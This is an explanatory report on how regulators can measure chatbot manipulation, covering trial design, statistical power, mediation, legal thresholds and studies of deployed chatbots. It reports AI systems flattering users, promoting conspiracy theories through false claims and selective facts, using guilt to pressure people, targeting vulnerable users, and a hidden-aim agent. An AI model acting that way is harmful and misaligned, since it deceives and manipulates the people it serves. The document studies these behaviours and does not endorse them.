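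If users grow more confident without learning more, their judgement may be impaired. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, participants had to discover the rule "even numbers". Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average with an unmodified GPT model, but fell by 20.6 points with feedback that tended to contradict their guesses. The unmodified model had no instruction to persuade anyone, so this comes close to measuring unintended impairment, at least for a puzzle.

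Knowledge tests are better at detecting deception than pressure. A user who goes running to stop feeling guilty may know exactly what she is risking, and so would get full marks on the test. Poor understanding doesn't prove manipulation either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that AI conversations corrected people's beliefs without lastingly improving their ability to tell true claims from false ones, and few people would call those corrections manipulative.

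Fact-checking the chatbot's claims is cheaper because it requires no participants, and it would catch the false remark about swelling. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of this check. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, and 22.8% of the model's claims were clearly false. In a separate experiment, where the model was instructed to use only accurate arguments, 5.9% of its claims were false, but belief still rose by 4.6 points.

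Part of that drop occurred because the model sometimes refused to argue for the conspiracy. When it did argue for it, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect. It picked out suggestive facts and left out their context, which is called paltering. A fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will miss paltering, and will also pass "you'll be disappointed in yourself if you stop now", which makes no claim about the knee.

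### Keeping the information and removing the technique

Researchers can also keep the facts in a conversation and remove the suspect technique. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with a kind of conversation that is known to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the first study, 1,290 believers talked to one of several versions of a GPT-4 model. The usual version, which tried to persuade them, reduced belief by 10.9 points, and a version told to inform rather than persuade reduced it by 11.6. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

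This is good evidence that the conversations worked mainly through reasons. But the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the effect, so flattery or a warm tone could have contributed two or three points undetected.

Even a precise comparison of this kind measures only how much effect a technique has, not whether the technique works by impairing judgement. If a warm reply makes a defensive user read the evidence more carefully, the comparison will show an effect even though her reasoning has improved. Some techniques also can't be separated from the information. Paltering misleads through the selection of true facts, so a control with the same facts would also mislead, and one with different facts would no longer hold the information constant.

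### Whether people still respond to good reasons

People whose judgement is working should respond more to good reasons than to bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. In each of the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust the adviser, and the reliable one persuaded them far more often (67%) than the unreliable one (21%). Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

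Models also had little advantage when they argued for the truth, except among participants who were already very confident in their own answers.

The results do not establish that the models impaired anyone's judgement. Jones and colleagues had chosen difficult questions, which people in an earlier test answered correctly only 47% of the time. Anyone who couldn't tell good physics from bad already had that difficulty before the chatbot wrote anything. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers did not randomise it, so they can't tell whether it made people less careful.

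The test is more useful if researchers compare people's sensitivity to reasons with and without the technique. For example, volunteers could imagine either mild or severe knee pain, and researchers could randomly vary whether the chatbot's reply appeals to guilt.

| Would train today | Mild pain | Severe pain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply without guilt | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Reply with guilt | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

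In this invented example, guilt makes people more willing to train and less attentive to how badly they are hurt. A sentence about disappointment contains no information about their knees, so it gives them no reason to take severe pain less seriously. Taking it less seriously would therefore be much better evidence of impaired judgement than a higher average willingness to train. However, the pain is imaginary, and people may weigh real pain differently.

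### Whether people stand by the decision once they know

If manipulation works by getting around a person's judgement, she might reject its results when she learns what happened. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this by giving 2,012 frequent readers a real choice of e-books, through either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people whose chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those whose search engine only ranked these books higher.

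Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

A company could present this result as proof that its customers were content, even though participants could swap their book only for a dollar, not for another book. Someone may happily keep a thriller that she would never have picked without the sales talk. The reveal may also have put people off regardless of its content, since the share fell just as far in a group that had seen "Sponsored" labels all along.

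The conspiracy experiments have a similar problem. After the model had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had it correct its false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants clearly didn't endorse what the model had led them to believe, but the correction was also a persuasive conversation with an AI, so their final view isn't a neutral judgement of the first conversation.

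Disclosure during the conversation has had mixed results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw live notices naming its tactics and aim moved 3.3 points towards that aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't, a reduction of 78%. Yet *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports no such reduction in influence. People may well recognise flattery and still enjoy it. *DISARM* also had no group that saw such notices alongside honest advice, so we can't tell how much of its reduction came from better judgement and how much from general distrust.

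Asking people how free they felt is easier but less informative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants rated their own autonomy fairly high in every persuasion scenario, though those the agent persuaded tended to rate it lower. The lower ratings could mean that persuasion reduced their autonomy, or that people who gave in explained it to themselves afterwards as pressure.

Another problem with regret is that it depends on luck. A runner who tears a ligament will regret her run even if she thought it through, while one who was guilted into running may be grateful if her knee holds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for regret in real conversations, therefore counts it only when the user connects what she did to the AI's influence. This removes many false alarms but misses users who never noticed the influence.

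### Splitting an effect by its route

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. It seems to let an investigator divide the chatbot's effect into a part that passed through guilt and a part that passed through better information.

Suppose a randomised trial finds that guilt-laden replies make users four percentage points more likely to train and raise their feelings of guilt by one point on a ten-point scale. Among users who received the same kind of reply, each extra point of guilt goes with a chance of training that is three percentage points higher. The simplest version of the method multiplies these two numbers, 1 × 3, and attributes three of the four percentage points to guilt. The remaining percentage point is the direct effect, which includes every way the replies affected training other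 than through guilt.

The calculation is valid only under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, users must have received the guilt-laden replies by chance, which randomisation ensures. Second, among users who got the same replies and have the same recorded characteristics, the amount of guilt each one felt must be as good as random. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, notes that this second condition is often implausible, because the experiment doesn't randomise the mediator, which here is guilt. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), other causes of both the mediator and the outcome are often the main threat to such an analysis in randomised trials.

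In the wellbeing case, assigning replies at random doesn't prevent users' temperament from affecting how guilty they feel. The most obvious concern is anxiety about fitness. Suppose anxious users feel four points guiltier than calm ones and are 12 points more likely to train, whatever the chatbot writes. Each point of guilt will then go with three points more training even if guilt has no effect on anyone. The analysis would still attribute three points of the four-point increase in training to guilt, although the replies might have worked by reminding people of their training plan.

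The answer can also depend on which routes the analysis includes. When Liu and colleagues analysed why a language model was more persuasive than people, message length seemed to explain part of the effect when tested alone, but not when tested alongside other explanations. De Freitas and colleagues' finding that guilt didn't explain why people stayed with a companion app rests on the same kind of analysis, so it deserves the same caution.

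Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. Small's method avoids the second assumption by relying on the treatment changing the mediator more in some kinds of people than in others. But it assumes that the mediator's effect and the direct effect are the same for all of them. A second experiment that changes the guilt itself, for example by telling some users that everybody skips runs, would be more convincing, as long as it changed nothing else.

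### Whether an effects test would condemn good advice

The strongest objection to dropping the requirement of intent is that good persuasion would become suspect. A chatbot that talks an injured runner into resting, or a vaccine sceptic into getting vaccinated, changes what that person would otherwise have decided. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, with 903 participants, conversations that corrected conspiracy beliefs reduced those beliefs by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for conversations about something else. The manipulative agent in *DISARM* moved people 15.3 points. The two effects are too similar in size to show which one came from manipulation.

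The reply is that the law's target is impairment, not influence. Good health advice makes people better able to reach an informed decision.

The experiments support this reply fairly well for clear cases. The correction of conspiracy beliefs depended largely on facts, and telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken it. When the same team reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found that people who valued evidence over their existing beliefs changed their minds more than others did. The influence of the agent in *DISARM* mostly disappeared when people could see its tactics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because telling people that an AI wants to persuade them is a much milder warning than exposing a harmful aim. Still, the two kinds of influence differed in these tests, none of which required knowing what anyone intended.

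The measures are weaker for a product like the wellbeing chatbot, which may explain an injury accurately and add a guilt trip in the next sentence. None of these studies directly measured whether a technique made people worse at weighing reasons. A single test would leave the company an innocent explanation, but a regulator could build a reasonable case from several together, particularly if guilt made users respond less to how severe their pain was and they later rejected the decision they had made.

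The objection is also still partly valid for advice that is good but manipulative. If the chatbot used guilt to make injured users rest, the same tests might well find impaired judgement, and only the AI Act's requirement of significant harm would protect the chatbot.

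## How large and how certain an effect must be

Experiments on chatbots usually measure a difference between two groups in beliefs, behaviour or signs of impaired judgement. A regulator then has to decide whether the difference is due to chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and how sure she must be before she acts. Statistical significance bears only on the first question. A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter, and a trial can easily miss a serious one.

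Suppose a regulator suspects that the wellbeing chatbot's appeals to guilt push injured users into training. She runs a randomised trial in which some injured volunteers use the chatbot with these appeals and others use it without them. She doesn't know it yet, but 12% of injured users train when the chatbot makes the appeals and 10% train when it doesn't.

### Detecting a gap of two points

With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically moves the observed gap about 1.4 points up or down. Researchers call a gap significant at the 5% level if a technique with no effect would produce one at least that large in at most 5% of trials. Here the gap would have to reach about 2.7 points. The trial would detect the real two-point effect only about 30% of the time, and whenever it did, the observed gap would overstate the effect.

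A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 10% and 12%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840.

| Train without guilt | Train with guilt | People needed per group |
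|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |

Halving the gap a trial must detect nearly quadruples the number of people it needs. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues had about 190 people for each reply, which was more than enough to detect the large effects it found. A trial of that size would detect the regulator's two-point gap only about one time in ten.

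Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, developers should state what an experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. A regulator should ask the same of any trial the wellbeing company submits.

### What a small average can hide

The importance of a two-point effect depends on how many people use the product and what happens to them. If 2,000 injured users receive appeals to guilt, about 40 more of them will train, and if one in 50 of those tears a ligament, the appeals cause roughly one torn ligament. In a product with a hundred times as many users, the same effect causes about 80. The company would correctly describe the effect as two percentage points, and the regulator would correctly describe it as a 20% increase.

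An average can also make a large effect on a few people look like a negligible effect on everyone. Suppose the regulator asks volunteers to rate how willing they are to train, from 0 to 100, and the appeals raise the average by one point. That could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that 2% moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move at all (0.02 × 50 = 1).

Comparing the spread of answers in the two groups helps only a little. If the standard deviation is 25 points without the appeals, those 2% of users would raise it to about 26. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary* (2022) shows that the standard deviation of the individual effects must lie between the difference and the sum of these two figures, here between 1 and 51 points. The true value in this example is 7, but the same data would fit a small, nearly equal effect on every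 user or large effects in both directions.

Yes-or-no outcomes have a similar problem. The rates of 10% and 12% are compatible with very different numbers of people having been pushed into training:

| What guilt does to the user | Fewest pushed | Most pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she trains either way | 10% | 0% |
| Pushes her into training | 2% | 12% |
| Deters her from training | 0% | 10% |
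| Nothing: she rests either way | 88% | 78% |

In both columns, 10% of people train without the appeals and 12% train with them. So guilt could have pushed anywhere from 2% to 12% of people into training. The top of the range is far-fetched, because guilt would also have to deter everyone who would otherwise have trained. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) makes the general point that such limits are correct but are reached only in extreme cases.

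No trial can measure the exact share, because nobody receives both versions at once. But *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that information about people from before the trial can narrow the range. Suppose half the volunteers are beginners and half are experienced runners. With the appeals, the rate of training rises from 4% to 14% among the beginners and falls from 16% to 10% among the runners. The overall rates are still 10% and 12%. But guilt must have pushed at least 10% of the beginners into training, which is 5% of all volunteers, so the range is now 5% to 12%.

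If the regulator tests 3,840 people per group and observes rates of exactly 10% and 12%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. She can safely rely only on the bottom of that range, and even that is subject to chance. The company might respond that the appeals deterred other users, who were better off. That could count under the FTC's unfairness test, but it is a weaker answer under the AI Act, where the test is whether the system distorted the behaviour of the people it harmed.

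### Searching for vulnerable users

A minority of users may bear most of the harm, so the regulator will want to identify them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, learned to target 2% of its simulated users. She could divide her 7,680 volunteers by age, sex and experience into 20 equal subgroups and test each one. But if guilt affected nobody, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

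Suppose she finds that among young women who recently took up running, 19% train with the appeals and 10% without. In a single test, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. With 20 subgroups to choose from, she would find at least one such gap by chance about 20% of the time. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a reference work for US judges, should prompt them to ask about this, since it includes "How Many Tests Have Been Done?" among its questions about statistical evidence.

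The simplest remedy is pre-registration, which means publicly recording the planned tests before collecting the data. The transcripts already give the regulator a reason to look at users who told the chatbot they feel bad about their bodies. If she names that group in advance and tests no others, she doesn't need to correct for the other 19. If she finds an effect among young runners by searching through the groups, she should repeat the test on new volunteers from that group.

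She can also demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 results would have to meet a level of 0.25%, and the young runners' result would fail. The correction prevents most false alarms but also hides real effects. If guilt doubled the rate of training in one subgroup from 10% to 20%, a test with 192 people from each group would detect it 79% of the time at the usual level but only 40% of the time after the correction. Other corrections limit the share of positive findings that are false. They miss fewer real effects, and they are better suited to deciding where to investigate further than to deciding whether to impose a fine.

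A hierarchical model estimates all the subgroups together. It assumes that their effects vary around a common average, estimates how much they vary, and pulls each result towards that average, moving the noisiest results most. If the average gap is two points and the true subgroup effects typically differ from it by about two points, the model would reduce the young runners' nine-point gap to about four, which is probably a better estimate than nine. But it would also shrink the result of a small group that really did react differently from everyone else, which is the situation the regulator is worried about.

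She also can't show that young runners are especially vulnerable by finding a significant effect among them and no significant effect among other users, because the test on the other users may have missed an effect. She has to compare the two effects directly, which takes many more people. If the effects in two equal halves of her sample differed by as much as the average effect, she would need about four times as many volunteers to detect the difference, or roughly 15,360 per group.

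### Why finding nothing doesn't show safety

Suppose the company runs its own trial, with 500 people per group, and 11% train through their injuries with the appeals and 10% without them. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the company announces that guilt has no effect on its users. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, so the trial can't rule out five extra cases in every hundred injured users. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this kind of conclusion a fundamental misinterpretation, because the same result can occur when an effect is real but the trial is too small to detect it.

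A company can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest, then test whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. For safety, only an increase in harm matters, so the company needs to test only one direction.

The margin largely determines how big the trial must be. If guilt has no effect and 10% of both groups train, the company needs about 2,780 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. To rule out an increase of one point, it needs about 11,130. The wider margin would save the company a great deal of money, so the regulator should set the margin, or at least approve it, before the trial starts.

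*Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin for lower back pain of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the difference at which patients start to report feeling slightly better. But people influenced by a chatbot may not notice any difference, so the regulator would have to base her margin on the number of injuries she is willing to tolerate. With 200,000 injured users, a margin of one percentage point would allow up to 2,000 extra people to train.

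Researchers sometimes set the margin according to what an earlier study could have detected. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain stimulation experiment, sets it at the effect size that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. This is a sensible way to judge whether the original evidence was convincing, but a poor way to judge safety, because a smaller original trial produces a more lenient margin. In the guilt example, the margin would be about one point if the original trial had 3,840 people per group and about three points if it had 500.

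An effect can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. If 10.5% of 50,000 people train with the appeals and 10% of another 50,000 train without them, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant, but it also excludes an increase of a full point.

A chatbot can pass an equivalence test and still harm a minority of users. Even if exactly 10% of each group trained, guilt might have pushed some people into training and deterred an equal number. *What's the Harm?* concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" The company should also test the groups that the transcripts suggest are at risk, with enough people in each.

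### How a large trial can still mislead

A trial that starts with enough people can still lose too many before it ends. Suppose 10% of the volunteers in each group stop responding, and among the rest, 12% of the guilt group and 10% of the other group trained. If every missing person in the guilt group trained and every missing person in the other group rested, the true gap would be nearly 12 points. In the opposite case, the appeals would have reduced training by about 8 points. Neither extreme is likely, but users who tear a ligament may well delete a fitness app, and the regulator most needs to hear from them. Equal dropout in the two groups is only partly reassuring, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

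Volunteers who guess that the trial is about guilt may resist the appeals, or go along with them to please the researchers. The regulator can describe the trial more generally as a test of a fitness coach, then ask the volunteers at the end what they thought it was about. Measuring training with a step counter instead of a questionnaire would also help, since people can change their answers more easily than their runs.

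People in the comparison group can also encounter the technique elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants without AI may use commercial tools after hours. If a quarter of the regulator's comparison group received similar, equally effective appeals from another app, 10.5% of that group would train instead of 10%. She would then need about 6,960 people per group instead of 3,840.

Several conversations with one user are less informative than the same number with different users, because a user who trains through one injury is likely to do so again. Suppose the regulator studies 384 people in each group, records ten conversations with each, and reports 3,840 conversations per group. If the correlation between a user's decisions is 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 700 independent conversations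 per group, far too few to detect a two-point gap reliably.

Effects can fade, so the best time to measure depends on what the regulator is trying to show. To study injuries, she should record behaviour soon after the reply. If she claims that guilt keeps people subscribing, she needs to measure months later. If the effect halves from two points to one in that time, a follow-up would need 14,750 people per group to detect it. A non-significant result with 3,840 per group therefore wouldn't show that the effect had disappeared.

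By then the company may also have replaced the model. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested differed in persuasiveness, so a regulator can't assume that a result applies to the next version. She can still use the old evidence to support a fine over past injuries, but she needs new evidence for an order about the current product. Counting appeals to guilt in the new version's replies is an easy first step, though she may also need another trial. She should ask the company early to preserve the old version.

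### Numerical thresholds in American discrimination law

American courts have decades of experience with numerical evidence of unintended effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a job requirement that disproportionately excludes one racial group can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend this, unless the requirement is related to the job. Agencies and courts then needed a way to decide which disparities count.

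Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under it, they generally regard a hiring practice as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold.

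Courts have also asked how likely a disparity is to arise by chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), 79% of a Texas county's population was Mexican-American, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand juries were. Random selection would have produced about 688. The Supreme Court observed that a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations", and the gap in this case was about 29 standard deviations.

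The four-fifths rule tests only how large a difference is, and the standard-deviation rule tests only whether chance could explain it. The table applies both rules to possible results of the guilt trial. The ratio is the lower rate of training divided by the higher one.

| Train without and with guilt | People per group | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 100 | 67% | 1.1 |
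| 10% and 12% | 1,000 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 83% | 2.8 |
| 10% and 10.5% | 50,000 | 95% | 2.6 |

The small trial fails the four-fifths rule even though its result could easily be chance, while the largest exceeds two standard deviations with an effect of only half a point. A regulator who applied the four-fifths rule to chatbots would also get different answers from the same trial depending on which outcome they counted. If 13% of users train when the chatbot uses guilt and 10% train when it doesn't, the ratio is 77%, below the 80% threshold. If the regulator counts the users who rest, 87% and 90%, the ratio is 97%.

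The rule's future is uncertain. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects alone. It would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still be liable for unintended effects. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the rescission wouldn't bind other agencies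 or end liability under the statute, which private plaintiffs and states can still enforce. The standard-deviation rule comes from court decisions, so it doesn't depend on the Guidelines.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would be weak support for a chatbot company arguing against effects-based tests in general. The Office's main objection is that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid liability, while a company that removes appeals to guilt to avoid a fine isn't discriminating against anybody. The Office leaves age discrimination aside because the Constitution doesn't treat age as it treats race.

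Two of the opinion's requirements would still strengthen a case against a chatbot. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The regulator's trial can address both, because it changes only the chatbot's appeals to guilt. She would also need to check how well the chatbot helps healthy users keep exercising when it makes no such appeals.

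### Evidence short of statistical significance

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered evidence from reports about individual patients rather than from a clinical trial. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam. Doctors and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it, but the company publicly dismissed any suggestion of a link. Investors sued for securities fraud. Matrixx argued that it had no duty to disclose such reports unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant.

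All nine justices rejected that argument. The mere existence of the reports wasn't enough, but the "something more" that was needed could come from their "source, content, and context", as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* quotes the Court. The Court also noted that doctors, regulators and courts frequently act on other evidence of causation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

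The Court in *Matrixx* held only that the investors' claim could go ahead, not that Zicam had damaged anyone's sense of smell. A possible harm can matter to a reasonable investor long before anyone has proved it. A regulator could cite *Matrixx* against the claim that evidence is worthless unless it is statistically significant, but not to justify a fine based on a few complaints.

In the wellbeing case, a dozen torn ligaments among 100,000 users would prove little, because people who exercise tear ligaments anyway. The injuries would be stronger evidence if the logs showed that most of these users had told the chatbot about their pain, received an appeal to guilt and gone running within hours. The evidence would be stronger still if such injuries became rarer after the company removed the appeals.

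### How the cost of a mistake should set the threshold

The regulator can act against a harmless chatbot or fail to act against a harmful one. The usual statistical conventions, which weren't chosen with harm from chatbots in mind, imply that the first mistake is about four times as bad as the second. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level accepts a 20% risk of missing the effect but only a 5% risk of a false alarm.

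A better approach is to start with the cost of each measure. Suppose a warning to injured users would cost the company €10,000 and would prevent €200,000 worth of injuries if the appeals are harmful. The warning is worth its cost if the probability that the appeals are harmful is above 5% (10,000 ÷ 200,000). The transcripts and some research on guilt might be enough to justify the warning.

An order to test the chatbot costs more. At €20 per volunteer, a trial with 7,680 people costs about €150,000. Suppose stopping a harmful technique would prevent €900,000 worth of injuries. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so its expected benefit is €720,000 if the appeals are harmful. It is therefore worth ordering if the probability that they are harmful is above about 21%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of AI's effects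 should show how it changes people's behaviour instead of giving a single yes or no. That suits decisions like these because the regulator can adjust her response to the size of the effect.

A fine requires a finding that the company broke the law. If fining an innocent company is four times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the regulator should be at least 80% sure before she fines it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough, which is the "more likely than not" standard. She usually can't choose this threshold, because the law sets the standard of proof. How bad each mistake would be matters more where the law leaves her a choice, such as whether to order a test or wait for more complaints.

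These percentages are probabilities that the chatbot does harm, and a significance level is not such a probability. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 chatbots, of which 50 have an effect like the one in the guilt trial and the rest have none. Trials with 80% power would detect 40 of the 50. About 24 of the other 950 would also show a significant increase in harm by chance, so a chatbot with a positive result would have only a 63% probability of being harmful. If half of the 1,000 were harmful, the probability would be 97%.

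If the threshold is 80%, the same trial result could therefore justify a fine in one case but not the other. A regulator who picks a chatbot at random should repeat the trial before she fines its maker. If she chose the wellbeing chatbot because its transcripts were already full of appeals to guilt, one good trial may be enough to show that the appeals change what users do.

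## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Volunteers in a trial know that researchers are watching them, and most trials end within a few weeks. People who use a chatbot in ordinary life have real injuries, quarrels and debts. Some have confided in it for months, and some are in a crisis that would lead an ethics board to exclude them from an experiment. A regulator who studies real use sees the people and the stakes that the law is about, but usually cannot assign users to groups at random.

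A chatbot's replies depend on who is writing to it, so users who receive different replies may already differ in other ways. Suppose the wellbeing company's logs show that 24% of injured users who received an appeal to guilt trained the next day, compared with 10% of those who received none. The appeals could have caused the whole difference of 14 percentage points. But if the chatbot makes them only to keen runners, 22% of whom would have trained anyway, the appeals added only two points. The regulator can't tell from the logs alone which explanation is right.

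### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The most relevant study of real conversations so far is probably *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

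A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
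|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development. A company that sells only wellbeing advice therefore can't judge its risk from an average that includes millions of requests for code.

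Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. For instance, it treated a technical glitch as proof that someone was stalking the user. Most of these users sought the validation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

The rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate. False flags are also a problem, as they are for judge models that count rare cues. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. The screening step, on the other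 hand, missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Carroll and colleagues had warned about this incentive. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, a preference model (a model that scores replies during training) neither clearly favoured disempowering replies nor discouraged them, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

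Disempowerment differs from manipulation, though. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message and sends it unchanged may count as disempowered without having been pressured. Conversely, the classifier could miss the wellbeing chatbot's appeals to guilt, because the category for value judgements covers users who hand their judgement over, and a runner with a sore knee may not have done so.

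The study also can't show what users would have done without Claude, because it had no comparison group. Someone who already believed his relatives were spying on him might have confronted them anyway. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't follow what happened next. They call for randomised trials and interviews with users to fill these gaps.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

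For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Heavy use could be a cause of dependence or a result of it, as in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which was part of the same project.

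In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The rate by user is usually more informative for a law that protects people, so a regulator should ask for it whenever a company reports how rare a problem is among its messages or conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

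On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these effects as unintended and explains how they arose.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

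OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy:

| Test | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | OpenAI tracked ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave the positive results more weight |

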